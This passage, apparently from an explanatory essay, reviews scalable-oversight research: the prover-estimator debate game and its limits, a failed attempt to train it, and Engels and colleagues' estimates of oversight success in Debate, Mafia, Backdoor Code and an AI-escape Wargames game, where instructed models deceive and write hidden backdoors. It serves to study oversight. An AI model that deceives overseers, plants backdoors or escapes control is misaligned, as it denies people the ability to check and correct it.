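A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a *ρ* of 10, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can add up to a 10 per cent chance that the conclusion fails. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a *ρ* of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. With a higher *ρ*, training needs more debates before the reward becomes informative. For five levels of subclaims, the number is on the order of 4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1,000, in the drug example and 10<sup>5</sup>, or 100,000, for the chain.

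The estimator can still defeat an unstable argument that is false, but it may also defeat one that is true, so the game is cautious but not fully reliable. A coding agent would have to support its change with enough overlapping tests that no single test was decisive, which might not be possible for some sound changes.

The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists, so training still has to find one. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, which nobody could run in practice. The limit on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that a particular verdict is right.

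Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models in this game, using Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and QuALITY reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a published transcript, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original question and the estimator's guesses stayed near 50 per cent.

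Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what the models can learn, and say they have not refuted the theory. Small models and noisy rewards could explain the failure equally well, because larger models at Google DeepMind learned from simpler debates. The experiment also used shallow debates and did not test obfuscated arguments, so it leaves open whether the game prevents them in practice.

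### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Evaluators can also measure how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than the overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games against each other, with one side as the overseer. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win ten games out of eleven.

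For each game, they fitted a line relating skill at that game to general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the target were rated 400 points above the first overseer. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which each model, once overseen, helps to oversee a stronger one, and every step has to succeed.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
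|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Success generally fell as the gap widened. Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent was far higher than the others', but barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin. Stronger judges did better in Debate, while stronger debaters had no clear advantage. In Backdoor Code, the game closest to the engineer's job, the attackers' skill rose faster with general ability than the overseers' did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote working backdoors, though these were no harder to detect.

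These percentages are rough because they extend straight lines fitted to results from simple games, and because the researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to. Engels and colleagues also note that the backdoors were often obvious to people. The trend is more useful than the figures. A developer could test the same descriptions on senior engineers, newcomers and several model judges, and check whether decision uplift shrinks as the reviewers get weaker relative to the agent. If it does, a good result with the strongest reviewers probably overstates how well they would oversee a more capable agent.

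### Tests without an answer key

Few experiments have tried tasks without answers that can be checked automatically. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that repeatable sandwiching tests are hard to devise, which is why researchers often hide a story from the judge and treat someone who has read it as the expert. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a more realistic task. People with limited software expertise describe a program they want, and a model turns their wishes into a specification. An expert who didn't help write the specification then evaluates it. Because the expert's judgement replaces an answer key, this method can be used on fuzzier tasks, but not on tasks that are too hard for experts to judge.

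The evidence for using a stronger model as the reference instead is discouraging. Guan and Hou used stronger models to decide whether the final subclaims were true, taking a majority vote over several checks. The resulting rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the same trick misled both the gold-standard judge and the judges used in training. A stronger judge is more useful if evaluators first test it on expert-labelled cases similar to the ones it will decide.

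Bowkis and colleagues propose taking research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ended, and testing whether non-experts could reach the right conclusions with the model's help. The model can't have memorised the answers, and the questions required scientific judgement. But the problems would still be ones that people managed to solve, and few such problems exist for the newest models. Bowkis and colleagues report no results from this test.

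Some decisions also depend on combining many pieces of evidence, and testing on single cases with known answers doesn't measure how well that is done. Suppose ten studies each support the claim that a new AI system is safe, but all rest on the same doubtful assumption. If the assumption is false, all ten can be wrong, so an overseer could judge every study correctly and still be far too confident about the system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to handle such shared uncertainty, and they suggest testing AI systems on predicting events that are linked in this way.

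Even waiting may not answer questions of value. Michael argues that debate could at best lead to the conclusions a sufficiently thoughtful person would reach, but people are often mistaken about what they want and can be manipulated into wanting something else. He suggests helping people reflect on their aims and then asking whether they prefer the revised aims, but accepts that manipulation could produce the same preference.

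Even when outcomes eventually show whether a decision was right, they may come too late to help. An engineer who approves a faulty change can usually reverse it and add the case to the next test. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that people might release a powerful AI system after wrongly judging it safe, and that it could cause catastrophic harm before anyone discovered the error.
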